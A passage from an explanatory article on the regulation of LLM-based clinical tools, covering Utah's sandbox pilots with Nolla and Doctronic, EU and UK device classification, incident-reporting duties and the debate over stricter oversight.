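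Utah became involved because states regulate who may practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA review. The FDA declined to comment on the earlier Doctronic pilot, calling the matter outside its purview, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

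The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. From Class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product before sale. The EU's AI Act will add duties for such medical AI, but they did not yet apply in December 2026. The UK has kept an older system that puts more software in Class I, where manufacturers declare for themselves that they meet the requirements.

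Graham, Auger and colleagues describe the regulatory status of several LLM products in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, a review that cites the March 2026 preprint on AMIE. Heidi, which writes notes from consultations, was in the UK's Class I. Dr Valmed, in the EU's Class IIb, was the only product approved to provide diagnostic decision support with an LLM. No LLM tool was approved to take a history interactively and make a diagnosis. Graham, Auger and colleagues expect new rules in all three places, probably with provisions for software updates and long-term monitoring, but consider their content very uncertain.

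Once a product counts as a medical device, the duty to report serious errors falls mainly on its manufacturer.

| | Who must report | What they report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days |
| US | Hospitals and some other facilities, but not physicians' offices | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
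| EU | Manufacturers | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| Great Britain | Manufacturers | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

These reporting duties begin when someone connects the harm with the product, which is unlikely when the harm comes from a question the system didn't ask. If the man with "indigestion" had a heart attack at home, his family might never mention the chatbot, and his physician would see no sign of a malfunction in the summary. The manufacturer might then never hear about the incident and so couldn't report it.

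The contract for the Nolla pilot goes further in some respects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires reporting to the state and allows the company to share de-identified data with outside auditors the office has vetted. The company may not use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output, and federal law still applies.

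### Whether the rules should be stricter

The sharpest dispute over these rules so far is about Doctronic's pilot in Utah. On 20 April 2026, the state's medical board recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because the patient may have side effects, be taking a new drug that interacts with the old one, or no longer benefit from the treatment. It also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before any pilot starts.

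The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review. It described the agreements as a way to judge whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules. The reported incidents support the state to some extent, because they were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions, according to Hooper Lundy.

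The board has the better argument about the interview. If the AI never asks about a new drug, the record contains nothing about it that could reveal a conflict, so the case looks simple and isn't escalated. The supervising clinicians' decisions have the same weakness as a standard if they were based on the answers the AI collected. The American Medical Association makes a related objection, reported by Dinsmore, that the system lacks the full clinical context and the accountability to decide on refills independently.

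The main argument against stricter rules is that without these systems, many patients would get no care or worse advice. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the company aims to reach people who would otherwise face long waits or go without care. Graham and colleagues, who want careful testing, also warn that patients will turn to unregulated general-purpose chatbots if nothing better is available. A rule that delays a specialised system by two years doesn't stop patients from asking a general one about indigestion. Requiring a full review of every software update could also keep an older model in use after a safer one exists.

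Graham and colleagues propose loosening oversight as evidence accumulates. At first a clinician approves everything. Later the system acts within set limits while a clinician monitors it, and eventually it may act alone. Utah's stages follow much the same order, but Nolla advances from one stage to the next after a certain number of patients. A patient count is easy to verify, but 100 approved prescriptions are weak evidence if the physicians saw only the AI's own record of the case. A stronger condition would be that clinicians had re-interviewed a random sample of patients and rarely found an important fact that the AI had missed.

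Regulators could ask for that evidence without permanently requiring a physician to approve every case. They could also require developers to keep transcripts, publish their red-flag lists and report how many audited interviews left out an item. Small companies would find these audits hardest to afford. But developers who had to look for missed questions would find errors that stay hidden when they only have to report known harm.
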